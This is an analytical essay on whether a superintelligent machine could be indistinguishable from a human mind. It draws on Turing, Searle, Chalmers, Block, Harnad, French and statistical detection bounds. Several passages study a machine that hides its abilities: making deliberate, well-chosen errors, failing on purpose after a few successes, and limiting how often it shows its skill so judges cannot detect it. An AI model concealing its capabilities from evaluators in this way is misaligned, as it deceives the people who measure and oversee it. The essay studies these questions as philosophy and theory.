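# Whether a superintelligence could be indistinguishable from a human mind

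## The idea of a superintelligent human-like mind, and the objection to it

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, is a hypothetical machine with a mind of its own. Some writers describe it as both indistinguishable from a human mind and far more capable than any human mind. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021), an explanatory page for a general audience, describes machines "that are indistinguishable from the human mind" and credits them with "the ability to solve an unlimited range of problems". Critics object that these claims contradict each other, since people could distinguish a machine from a human mind if it solved problems no human could. They also question the assumption, which often accompanies such descriptions, that great intelligence requires one particular kind of mind, usually one like ours.

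Both criticisms concern how a system's level of intelligence relates to its human-likeness. Level of intelligence is how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks, whatever means it uses. Human-likeness is how closely a system resembles people, in what it does or how it does it. The question is whether these can vary separately, and in particular whether a system could have a very high degree of both.

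IBM words this loosely and probably did not mean to describe a superintelligence. In the same sentence that mentions an unlimited range of problems, IBM describes the machine's intelligence and self-awareness as "equal to those of humans", and further down the page it places artificial superintelligence in a separate category above strong AI. Read charitably, "unlimited range" means that no subject is closed to the machine. Read literally, it describes an ability that no human has, even though the same sentence claims equality with humans.

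### How "strong AI" came to imply a level

The term "strong AI" originally referred to a view about computers and minds, not to a level of intelligence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands and has other mental states. He contrasted this with weak AI, the view that computers contribute to the study of the mind as useful tools for testing psychological theories.

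Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, although the story doesn't say, and Schank's programs could draw the same kind of inference. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story and that its workings explained how people understand stories. Neither claim depended on how capable the program was, so a program that could only answer questions about restaurants would still have been strong AI in Searle's sense if it understood the stories.

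Searle argued that it did not. In the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room, he sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for responding to Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, with other Chinese symbols. The instructions are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", yet he understands none of them. Searle already uses the word "indistinguishable" here, but he compares the answers with those of ordinary speakers, and nothing in the room is superhuman.

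Later writers, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, used "strong AI" for machine intelligence that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. A newer IBM page, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), again reserves the term for a conscious mind and adds that the concept is "not explicitly concerned with relative performance on various tasks". It uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. On this account, a conscious machine with the intellect of an average person would be both strong AI and AGI without being a superintelligence.

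The meaning of "AGI" has shifted in much the same way. According to an essay in Aeon, some commentators apply the term to existing language models simply because these can do things nobody explicitly trained them to do, while others reserve it for "god-like" systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Because these terms are used so loosely, a writer can start by describing a machine that is like a person and end up describing one that exceeds everyone, without noticing the change.

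### Three definitions of superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, which would design better ones still. The definition of superintelligence that most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026).

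David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into a scale with three marks. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If I(x) stands for the intelligence of x, the last condition is

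I(machine) − I(most intelligent human) ≥ I(most intelligent human) − I(mouse).

The first two marks require only a ranking of minds by intelligence, but the third compares one gap with another, so it also requires distances between minds. Chalmers acknowledges that someone might deny that any single property should be called "intelligence", but he assumes a common measure for simplicity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are among those who reject this assumption.

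Chalmers also stipulates that speed is separate from intelligence, so a machine that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He treats intelligence as a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, which lets him set aside Searle's worry that a machine with the right outputs might understand nothing. A superintelligence in this sense need not be conscious or work like a brain.

The three definitions cover slightly different sets of machines. A machine that far outdoes every human at everything except judging when a joke has gone too far would fail Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities. It could satisfy Bostrom's, which covers virtually all of them, and Chalmers's, which depends on an overall measure. All three definitions compare achievements without specifying how the machine must reach them, so none requires it to resemble a person.

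One reason to expect a superintelligence to be human-like comes from a common picture of how AI will progress. Chalmers's argument runs from AI to AI+ to AI++, and one of his routes to the first stage, human-level AI, is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the first human-level machine were a copy of a human mind, and engineers then improved it into a superintelligence, the result would at least have developed from a human-like mind.

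### Strict AGI, and two ways of being like a person

Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, objects to a more general form of this picture, which she calls the Standard View. On this view, AGI comes first and soon afterwards improves itself into superintelligence. She thinks the problem lies in what people commonly mean by AGI, which is a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's, whether or not it runs the same algorithms. She calls this "strict AGI".

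A system fails to meet the definition of strict AGI if it does either worse or much better than a normal person. Schneider argues that the chatbots of the time failed in both directions. They fabricated answers and flattered their users' opinions in ways that most adults do not, but they could also write a ten-page paper in seconds. If engineers fixed all the deficits, the chatbots would meet the definition only in a "dumbed down" form, and Schneider finds it hard to see why a designer would suppress a valuable skill just to satisfy a definition. She concludes that superintelligence might arrive without strict AGI ever having existed.

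Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and they add that the conclusion holds even for someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence. A climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit, but need not take the same path as other climbers. Similarly, a machine rising from below human level to above it must pass through human level, but it could still be stronger than people at some tasks and weaker at others when it does, so its ability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses, need never match ours.

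Strict AGI concerns only behaviour, but a machine could resemble a person in other ways too. It is outwardly human-like if it behaves like a person, including in its errors, speed and style, and inwardly human-like if similar processes produce its behaviour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw this distinction in terms of "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us in tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same underlying cognitive mechanisms. They list several things that affect familiarity, including the shortcuts a system relies on, how far it works in serial or in parallel, how it checks itself for errors, and the habits it has picked up from a culture.

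Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show that a system can match human judgments through a different process. A good classifier labels ordinary photographs as a person would, but researchers can make it badly mislabel a picture by altering the image in ways that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) which indicate that the classifier is responding consistently to image features that people cannot see.

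Familiarity in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on who "we" are. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and a neighbour's is more familiar to a city-dweller than a typical hunter-gatherer's. "Indistinguishable from a human" therefore needs a reference group, and Schneider's "normal human" is one choice among several.

### The objection in premises

With these terms in place, the charge of contradiction looks like this:

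1. A machine that is indistinguishable from a human is one that no observer can tell from a human.
2. A superintelligent machine does things that no human can do.
3. If a machine does things that no human can do, an observer can tell it from a human by that fact.
4. Therefore no machine is both superintelligent and indistinguishable from a human.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a machine were both superintelligent and indistinguishable from a human mind. It would do things that no human can do (premise 2), so an observer could tell it from a human (premise 3). This contradicts premise 1, by which no observer could. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to do little more than spell out the two definitions, and premise 3 connects them.

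The idea behind premise 3 goes back to Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. The questioner could set some hard arithmetic and see which candidate is too accurate. Turing replied that the machine would make deliberate mistakes. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) extends the point to ability in general. Programs that play the board game Go went from strong amateur to superhuman within months, and once a system has passed human level, its designers must deliberately limit it if it is to pass as human. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the test is aimed at the intelligence of most people, who make mistakes, so a machine that made none would stand out. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) likewise describes the game as a test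 of human-likeness and only indirectly of intelligence.

Judges sometimes reason as premise 3 suggests. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports that one judge in such a contest mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The judge applied the right kind of rule but underestimated how much a person can know.

Turing's reply also highlights that premise 2 is about what the machine does, rather than what it is able to do. A machine that hides its skill at arithmetic can do what no human can, but it doesn't do so during the conversation.

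### The separate assumption about kinds of mind

Second, the critics dispute the causal claim that only one kind of mind can reach such a level. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held a version of it. In the Aeon essay's summary, he argued that people cope with unpredictable situations because their bodies shape what they can do and their needs organise what they care about, and that machines without bodies and needs will never match us. The Standard View contains a weaker version, in which every route to superintelligence must pass through human-like AGI.

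*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures, so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to be good at the same tasks as people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare intelligence to flight, which evolved independently in several lineages with quite different anatomy.

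A person can accept either the objection or this assumption without the other. If only a human-like mind could be superintelligent, and no human-like mind could be, then superintelligence is impossible. But this follows only if "human-like" means the same thing in both claims. For example, someone can consistently think that superintelligence needs human-like processes and that it would behave in unhuman ways.

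### Which combination is in dispute

Crossing the two properties gives four combinations:

| | Human level | Far above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | An emulation of an ordinary person's brain, of the kind in Chalmers's argument (imagined) | A machine that fits IBM's description literally: indistinguishable from a human mind, yet able to solve an unlimited range of problems (imagined) |
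| **Not human-like** | A system whose unusual strengths and weaknesses balance out at about human level, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest (imagined) | A superintelligence that develops from chatbots without ever meeting strict AGI, as Schneider suggests (imagined) |

The top-right cell is the disputed one. The cell below it has some partial real examples. Bergmann and Downie list Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than any scientist. These examples are partial because each system exceeds people at one task, while level of intelligence concerns a range of tasks.

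Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, support the general idea behind such a table. They call human-like and human-level intelligence "logically independent" and give two cases. A system may reach human level by means quite unlike ours, and a system organised along human lines may perform well below human level. The first case belongs at the bottom left of the table, and the second falls below its range. Neither is an example of the disputed combination. By "human-like" they mean thinking through processes comparable to ours, which is inward human-likeness. The objection set out in premises concerns what an observer can detect from a machine's behaviour, so it applies primarily to outward human-likeness.

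## What "indistinguishable" can mean, and when the contradiction is real

How well the objection works depends on what "indistinguishable" means. On the strictest reading, two things are indistinguishable only if they are alike in every respect. Suppose a superintelligent machine can solve some problem that no human can solve. It then differs from every human in at least one respect, so it cannot be indistinguishable from any of them. On this reading the contradiction is real, even if nobody ever notices the difference.

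Hardly anyone can mean this, though, because it also makes every person distinguishable from every other. Two sisters, for example, differ in their memories and fingerprints. A machine of ordinary intelligence would also be distinguishable from a human, if only because somebody built it. The cognitive scientist Harnad (2001) sets this difference aside as trivial in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. A usable definition must specify which differences count and who is looking for them.

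### Indistinguishable to whom, on which tasks, and for how long

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will misidentify the players as often as before.

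He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. (Experimenters have since reported success in a version of the game, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.) The forecast fixes a judge, a set of tasks, a length of time and a margin. In general terms, a machine is indistinguishable from people to judge J, on tasks T, for time t and within margin ε, if

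P(J identifies the machine correctly after time t on tasks T) ≤ ½ + ε.

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so Turing's forecast sets ε at 0.2.

On this reading, a machine of far greater ability gives itself away only if the tasks include something it does better than people, it uses that ability in front of the judge, and the judge can recognise the result in the time available. An average judge who receives a correct proof of a famous open conjecture may be unable to tell it from an amateur's confident but wrong attempt. A mathematician could tell, but perhaps only after weeks of checking.

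Turing designed his test to exclude physical differences. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But he thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, so the test still includes the intellectual tasks where a superintelligence would stand out.

Turing's choice of judge also matters. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, suggests that Turing preferred ordinary people because he thought experts were biased against machines. In a 1948 report, Turing observed that we feel little temptation to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. *Normality and the Turing Test* adds that the "average interrogator" is best understood as a statistical abstraction that combines the verdicts of many judges. If so, a machine could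 pass even if a few judges identified it every time.

### Turing on machines that are too good

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once with slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise lose because it does something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but said it wouldn't matter if someone built a machine that played well. So passing is evidence of a machine's intelligence, but we can't infer much from failure. A superintelligence that made no effort to imitate people would presumably lose.

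The objection overlooks that, in arithmetic at least, the more able party can imitate the less able, but not the other way round. A fast and accurate calculator can slow down and make errors to match a slow and inaccurate one.

One of Turing's sample questions asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong. The columns, from the right, go as follows:

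- units: 7 + 4 = 11, write 1 and carry 1
- tens: 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, write 2 and carry 1
- hundreds: 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, write 7 and carry 1
- thousands: 4 + 0 + 1 = 5
- ten thousands: 3 + 7 = 10

The correct total is 105721. The witness's answer has a 6 in the hundreds column, which is what a person gets by adding 9 and 7 and forgetting the carried 1. Turing never comments on the mistake or says whether the witness is a machine or a man. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* interprets the witness as a machine and the mistake as deliberate, because a mathematician as good as Turing is unlikely to have left it there by accident. Turing's later remark that a machine could make arithmetical mistakes on purpose fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it. The 30-second pause would also help the deception, since an electronic computer could do the sum much faster.

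A machine that errs on purpose has to choose its errors well. If the witness had answered 12, the interrogator would have become suspicious for a different reason. Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. *Normality and the Turing Test* raises the same difficulty for language models: engineers could train them to err, but the errors would have to be ones that normal people make, and identifying those is itself a research problem.

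Gonçalves disputes that Turing wanted trickery. On his interpretation, Turing expected human fallibility to arise as a by-product of learning from experience, and meant to exclude machines that engineers had designed specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing described rigging a machine's education to produce an intended structure as "a gross form of cheating". This is hard to reconcile with the reply about arithmetic, which concerns a machine "programmed for playing the game". The two passages seem to describe different machines. A machine that gets sums wrong because it learned arithmetic the way people do is no better at arithmetic than they are. Only a machine that has the right answer and gives a wrong one could be both superhuman and hard to tell from a person.

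*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, criticises the test for requiring deception and discouraging highly intelligent behaviour, since the machine must not appear "inhumanly smart". The criticism is fair, though the test discourages only the display of great intelligence.

### Having an ability and showing it

Is a machine that hides its ability indistinguishable from a person, or does it only seem so? The philosopher Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, draws a distinction that helps here, between a disposition to behave in some way and a capacity to do so. To a first approximation, a disposition links inputs to outputs, while a capacity also depends on the system's internal state:

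- disposition: if input i occurs, the system produces output o
- capacity: if the system is in state s and input i occurs, the system produces output o

In people, the relevant states include beliefs and desires. An intelligent person who perfectly feigns stupidity has no disposition to give sensible answers, but he still has the capacity to, because he would give them if his desires were different.

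Now suppose the input is a request to prove a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove. A person would reply that they can't, and so would a superintelligent machine that wants to pass as a person. If the machine stopped wanting to pass, it would produce the proof, but the person couldn't, whatever they wanted. While the machine is pretending, the two have the same dispositions but different capacities.

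The argument for a contradiction is unclear about this difference. Its premise is that a superintelligent machine does things no human can do, and its conclusion is that an observer can tell the machine from a human. If "does" means "is able to do", the definition of superintelligence supports the premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the observer may never see the ability. If "does" means "does in front of the observer", the inference is much stronger, but the definition doesn't support the premise, because it doesn't require the machine to perform on every occasion. The argument therefore fails for a machine that can pass as human when it chooses.

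Whether such a machine is indistinguishable from a human depends on which circumstances count. An adult who lets a child win at chess may look no stronger than the child during that game, but the difference appears if someone bets money on the next one. Similarly, the machine can't be told apart from a human while it is trying to pass as one, but it can be across the full range of circumstances it might be in. IBM's machine is supposed to solve an unlimited range of problems, and anyone who saw it solve the hardest ones would know that it was not an ordinary person. It could still chat as an ordinary person with some people and deliver proofs only to others.

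### Where greater ability would show on Harnad's ladder

Harnad requires a machine that really has the capacity to perform as people do, for a lifetime and with any number of correspondents. He considers it scientifically meaningless to fool 70 per cent of people once, for five minutes. He ranks the possible tests from fragments of human ability up to complete physical likeness. He asks whether the machines that pass have minds and does not discuss machines that exceed us, but we can infer from his definitions where greater ability would show.

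| Level | What has to match | Where greater ability would show |
|---|---|---|
| t1 ("toy") | A fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess | In the fragment itself, though the system's lack of other abilities already sets it apart |
| T2 ("pen-pal") | Everything people can do in written conversation | In answers that are too good or too fast, unless the machine holds back |
| T3 (robotic) | All of that, and everything people can do with their bodies | In speech, movement and perception, unless the machine holds back |
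| T4 (internal) | All of that, and the internal workings of the brain | Inside the machine, even when it holds back |
| T5 (physical) | All of that, down to the molecules | Inside the machine, as at T4 |

At T4, a machine can no longer hide an ability, because hiding it is itself an internal process that an examiner could see. Suppose a machine works out that the sum is 105721, changes one digit, and types 105621. A person might give the same answer after forgetting to carry the 1, but that person never had the correct total. An examiner who followed the machine's internal steps would find the correct total, followed by a step that altered it. More generally, if a machine matches a particular person in all its internal workings, it will respond as that person would in any situation, so it cannot be more able. The contradiction at T4 and T5 is therefore nearly as strong as on the strictest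 reading.

T3 lies in between. Harnad thinks that blushing, heart rate and pupil dilation arguably belong to it, so a robot concealing something would have to control these as well. Language models don't have to control such signs. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-4, Harnad compares the model's purely verbal capacity with T2 and denies that it has the direct sensory and bodily contact with the world that T3 requires.

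Harnad thinks that T3 is the level that matters. He imagines nine man-made friends whom you have known for forty years without suspecting what they were. Three match us only up to T3, three up to T4 and three up to T5. He expects people to say that none of them should lose their civil rights. That is a reason to disregard internal differences when deciding whether something has a mind, but not when judging how able it is.

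### Questions that detect a human life

A lack of human experience could expose a machine, as could greater ability. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) argues that an interrogator can unmask any machine that has not experienced the world as people have, however intelligent it is.

French compares Turing's imitation game to a test for flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's two philosophers cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to count anything they cannot tell from a seagull on radar as flying. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. The philosophers have devised a test for flying as a Nordic seagull does it, and French thinks Turing similarly devised a test for intelligence as humans have it.

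The questions that expose the machine are ones French calls "subcognitive", which reveal unconscious associations between concepts. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator measures these recognition times in a sample of people. The interrogator then gives both candidates the same task and judges the one whose results are closer to the sample's average to be the human.

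Other questions look more innocent, such as how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people find it awful because it calls up "ugly" and "blob". But "Flugly" is quite a good name for a teddy bear, since it also calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". French adds that these questions would also single out a person with eyes on their knees, although nobody thinks that the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

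If French is right, a superintelligence could fail for reasons that have nothing to do with being superintelligent. His argument seems weaker, however, against a superintelligence than against the computers he had in mind. He reasons that programmers could not work out all the associations in advance, so virtually the only way for a machine to acquire them is to live a human life. But predicting how people will rate an invented word is a cognitive task, and a superintelligence exceeds people at virtually all of those. It might infer the associations from the vast amount people have written. French's examples do establish that a machine would have to acquire human-likeness separately from skill at arithmetic or proof.

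### Alike in kind but not in degree

IBM's phrase is "indistinguishable from the human mind", but a machine that behaves like a human may not have a mind like a human's. Block illustrates this with a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The list is very long but finite. A typist with a vocabulary of 10,000 words who types 60 words a minute could produce 10,000³⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, different hours of text, and only some of these are sensible conversations. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one at random and types the next line from it.

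This machine could give an interrogator sensible replies for an hour, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason. If intelligence is instead measured by how well a system achieves goals, the machine would do about as well as Aunt Bertha at holding a conversation. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Even if he is right, the machine could still pass for a person in conversation while working nothing like one.

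Block does not think that intelligence requires human processes. He imagines Martians who behave just like us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

The opposite case is a mind that works as ours does but much better. French provides some support for this idea. He argues that if neural mechanisms are essentially the same across species, we should treat intelligence as a continuum that runs from spiders through sparrows, dogs, monkeys and eight-year-old children to adults. A mind that extended this continuum beyond adults, using the same mechanisms, would without contradiction be both inwardly human-like and more intelligent than any human.

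"Indistinguishable" is a poor word for it, though. A few minutes of conversation would usually distinguish an eight-year-old from an adult, and presumably an adult from a mind further along the series. The further the series goes, the less clear it is that the last mind is still a human kind of mind. Chalmers's standard for superintelligence requires a machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Mice have neurons that work much like ours, but nobody says a mouse has a human mind.

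### Why superintelligence need not pass through strict AGI

Schneider argues that strict AGI is not a necessary stage because she doubts that designers would "dumb down" a system's best skills to fit a definition. She calls the chatbots of 2024 savant systems because they combine extreme strengths with serious deficits. Repairing the deficits would not make them match a normal human. For instance, human working memory holds only about three to seven items at a time, and a system with strict AGI would have to behave as if it had a similar limit. *Normality and the Turing Test* raises the same doubt about motives when it asks who needs machines that make mistakes.

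Designers sometimes have reasons to make a machine seem more human than it is. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of Google's voice assistant Duplex, which impressed audiences with "umms and ahhhs" that its programmers had put in by hand. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, so that judges would excuse its mistakes. But these designers changed only what their systems displayed and did not remove a valuable skill.

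"Dumbing down" could mean either of these things. If designers remove the skills, the system stops being superhuman. If they only teach it to hold the skills back, it might satisfy a behavioural definition, and a superintelligence could then count as a strict AGI whenever it chose to act like one. But it would already be superintelligent, so this would not be a stage on the way to superintelligence. Schneider's conclusion holds under both interpretations.

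Schneider agrees with the Standard View that humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligence. She concludes that someone who watches for strict AGI as the warning sign could miss a savant system that is approaching superintelligence by another route. She leaves open whether any system will reach superintelligence, since AI might remain deficient in reasoning about, say, emotions or morality.

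### Which human is the standard

Schneider's comparison with a normal human is natural, but it could lead an interrogator to reject a real genius for being too clever. Turing once set the standard lower still. His 1948 version of the imitation game was limited to chess and used a rather poor human player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that this choice makes the person's behaviour more comparable to the machine's, because it gives intellectual search a larger role.

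If the standard is the best expert in each field, a machine can be much more able and still escape detection on any single subject. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- for every task, some human does it as well as the machine
- some human does every task as well as the machine

A machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would make the first claim true and the second false. An interrogator who asked only about tax law might take it for a tax lawyer, but one who also asked about Sanskrit grammar and topology would soon realise that no single person knows all this. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best specialists, so it would make both claims false if it used its full ability.

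The standard might also be humanity as a whole. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) ask whether "human-like intelligence" refers to individuals or to people collectively, and complain that researchers seldom address such questions explicitly. They add that people almost always think with the help of something else, such as paper, a laptop or a colleague. With a calculator, a person can answer Turing's sum correctly within seconds, so the interrogator can no longer use speed and accuracy in arithmetic to tell person from machine. Thousands of people working together for several decades can do a great deal that no individual could. Even a superintelligence might do nothing beyond their collective reach, but that would compare it with a whole civilisation, while IBM's description refers to a human mind.

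## How far an imitator can exceed those it imitates

A machine that holds back in conversation can be more capable than it appears. How much it can achieve while still passing for a person depends on how closely its behaviour matches human behaviour, and is partly a mathematical question.

### When behaviour is identical

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula for an agent's level of intelligence. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person or a program. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two tossed coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually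 notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
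- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
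- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

The formula represents an agent by its behaviour, π, and leaves out its internal workings. If two systems are equally likely to take each action after every possible history, they have the same π. They can therefore expect the same reward in every environment, so their scores must be equal. The same holds for any other measure that depends on behaviour alone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, rejects the extra weight for simple environments, but two systems with the same results will have equal totals under any weights. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Veness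 (2011) had to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but the two systems' exact scores are still equal.

The requirement of identical behaviour covers every possible history, including those in which the agent earns a reward for showing what it can do, so a machine that only hides its ability from an interrogator doesn't meet it. A machine that would behave exactly like some person in all circumstances can't be a superintelligence by any behavioural measure.

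### When behaviour is nearly identical

Now suppose the match is only approximate. A judge reads the transcript of a session with a witness, who is equally likely to be a person or a machine. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works out how well the best possible judge could do. This judge knows how likely each source is to produce each transcript and always names the more likely source, so the judge is wrong whenever the transcript came from the less likely one.

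For a simple case, suppose the judge sets one hard problem and the only thing that distinguishes transcripts is whether the witness solves it:

| | Probability for a person | Probability for the machine | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Doesn't solve it | 99% | 89% | 89% |

The numbers in the last column add up to 90 per cent, which is the overlap between the two sources. The judge's error rate is half the overlap, or 45 per cent, so the judge is right 55 per cent of the time.

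The rest, 10 per cent or 0.10, is the total variation distance between the sources, written d. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an equivalent definition: d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. In general,

P(the best judge is right) = ½ + d/2.

This limits how much better than people the machine can do. Let h be the probability that a person succeeds at some task in the session, and m the probability that the machine does. A simple judge could say "machine" after every success and "person" after every failure. This judge is right with probability

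½ × m + ½ × (1 − h) = ½ + (m − h)/2.

No judge does better than the best one, so the machine's success rate m can exceed the human rate h by at most d, the difference between how often the best judge is right and how often it is wrong. If the best judge is right 55 per cent of the time, d is 0.10, and on a task where people succeed 1 per cent of the time, the machine can succeed at most 11 per cent of the time. If the best judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the figure in Turing's forecast, d is 0.40 and the limit rises to 41 per cent. But Turing was describing an average interrogator, and the best judge would presumably do better.

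A machine that succeeded 99 per cent of the time on problems that people solve only 1 per cent of the time would be far outside these limits. The value of d would be at least 0.98, and the best judge could identify the machine at least 99 per cent of the time after a single session.

A similar limit applies to universal intelligence. Total reward in each environment lies between 0 and 1, and the environments' weights add up to at most 1. So if the distance between two agents' histories is at most d in every environment, their scores differ by at most d.

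*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a related result for a machine that is still learning to imitate someone. If an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The paper focuses on dangerous events, but the result also applies to a brilliant discovery that the demonstrator would almost never have made. This safety guarantee therefore also limits how inventive the imitator can be.

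### How repetition exposes a small advantage

A judge who is right only 55 per cent of the time after one session can do better by holding more. Suppose there are 50 independent sessions with the same witness, each with a new problem of the same difficulty. A person solves an average of 0.5 problems out of the 50, and the machine solves an average of 5.5. The judge guesses "machine" if the witness solves three or more. A person solves that many 1.4 per cent of the time and the machine 92.4 per cent of the time, so the judge is right just over 95 per cent of the time.

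The same thing happens with any fixed gap, however small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Schnell points out that a longer text doesn't guarantee this, since the added text may contain no new evidence.

The machine could try to avoid detection by counting its successes and failing on purpose after the second. Its sessions would no longer be independent, but we can treat the whole series as one long transcript and apply the bound to that. The machine therefore has to use its ability less often to stay hidden for longer. If the best judge of the whole series is right only 55 per cent of the time, the machine's chance of three or more successes is at most 11.4 per cent.

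### What the bound leaves open

All of this assumes the best possible judge, and real judges may be much worse. If a real judge is right 55 per cent of the time, d is at least 0.10 but could be close to 1.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had language models imitate and judge one another, and found large differences between judges. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with another copy of Claude as the judge, Claude's success rate rose from 40 per cent with one turn of conversation to 90 per cent with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, could hardly ever spot Gemini's imitation of it, however many turns it had. A better judge might have caught that imitation, so Ministral's failure doesn't show that it was nearly perfect.

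The bound also applies only to what appears in the transcript. If every judge asks about films and childhood memories, d might be close to zero even though the machine could design a new drug if someone asked. In Schnell's treatment, the judge looks for the line of questioning that makes d as large as possible, and can choose each question in light of the previous answers. The relevant d is the one for the most revealing questions, which judges may not ask. According to Mitropolsky and colleagues, only 3 per cent of conversations in recent tests with human judges used logic or mathematics.

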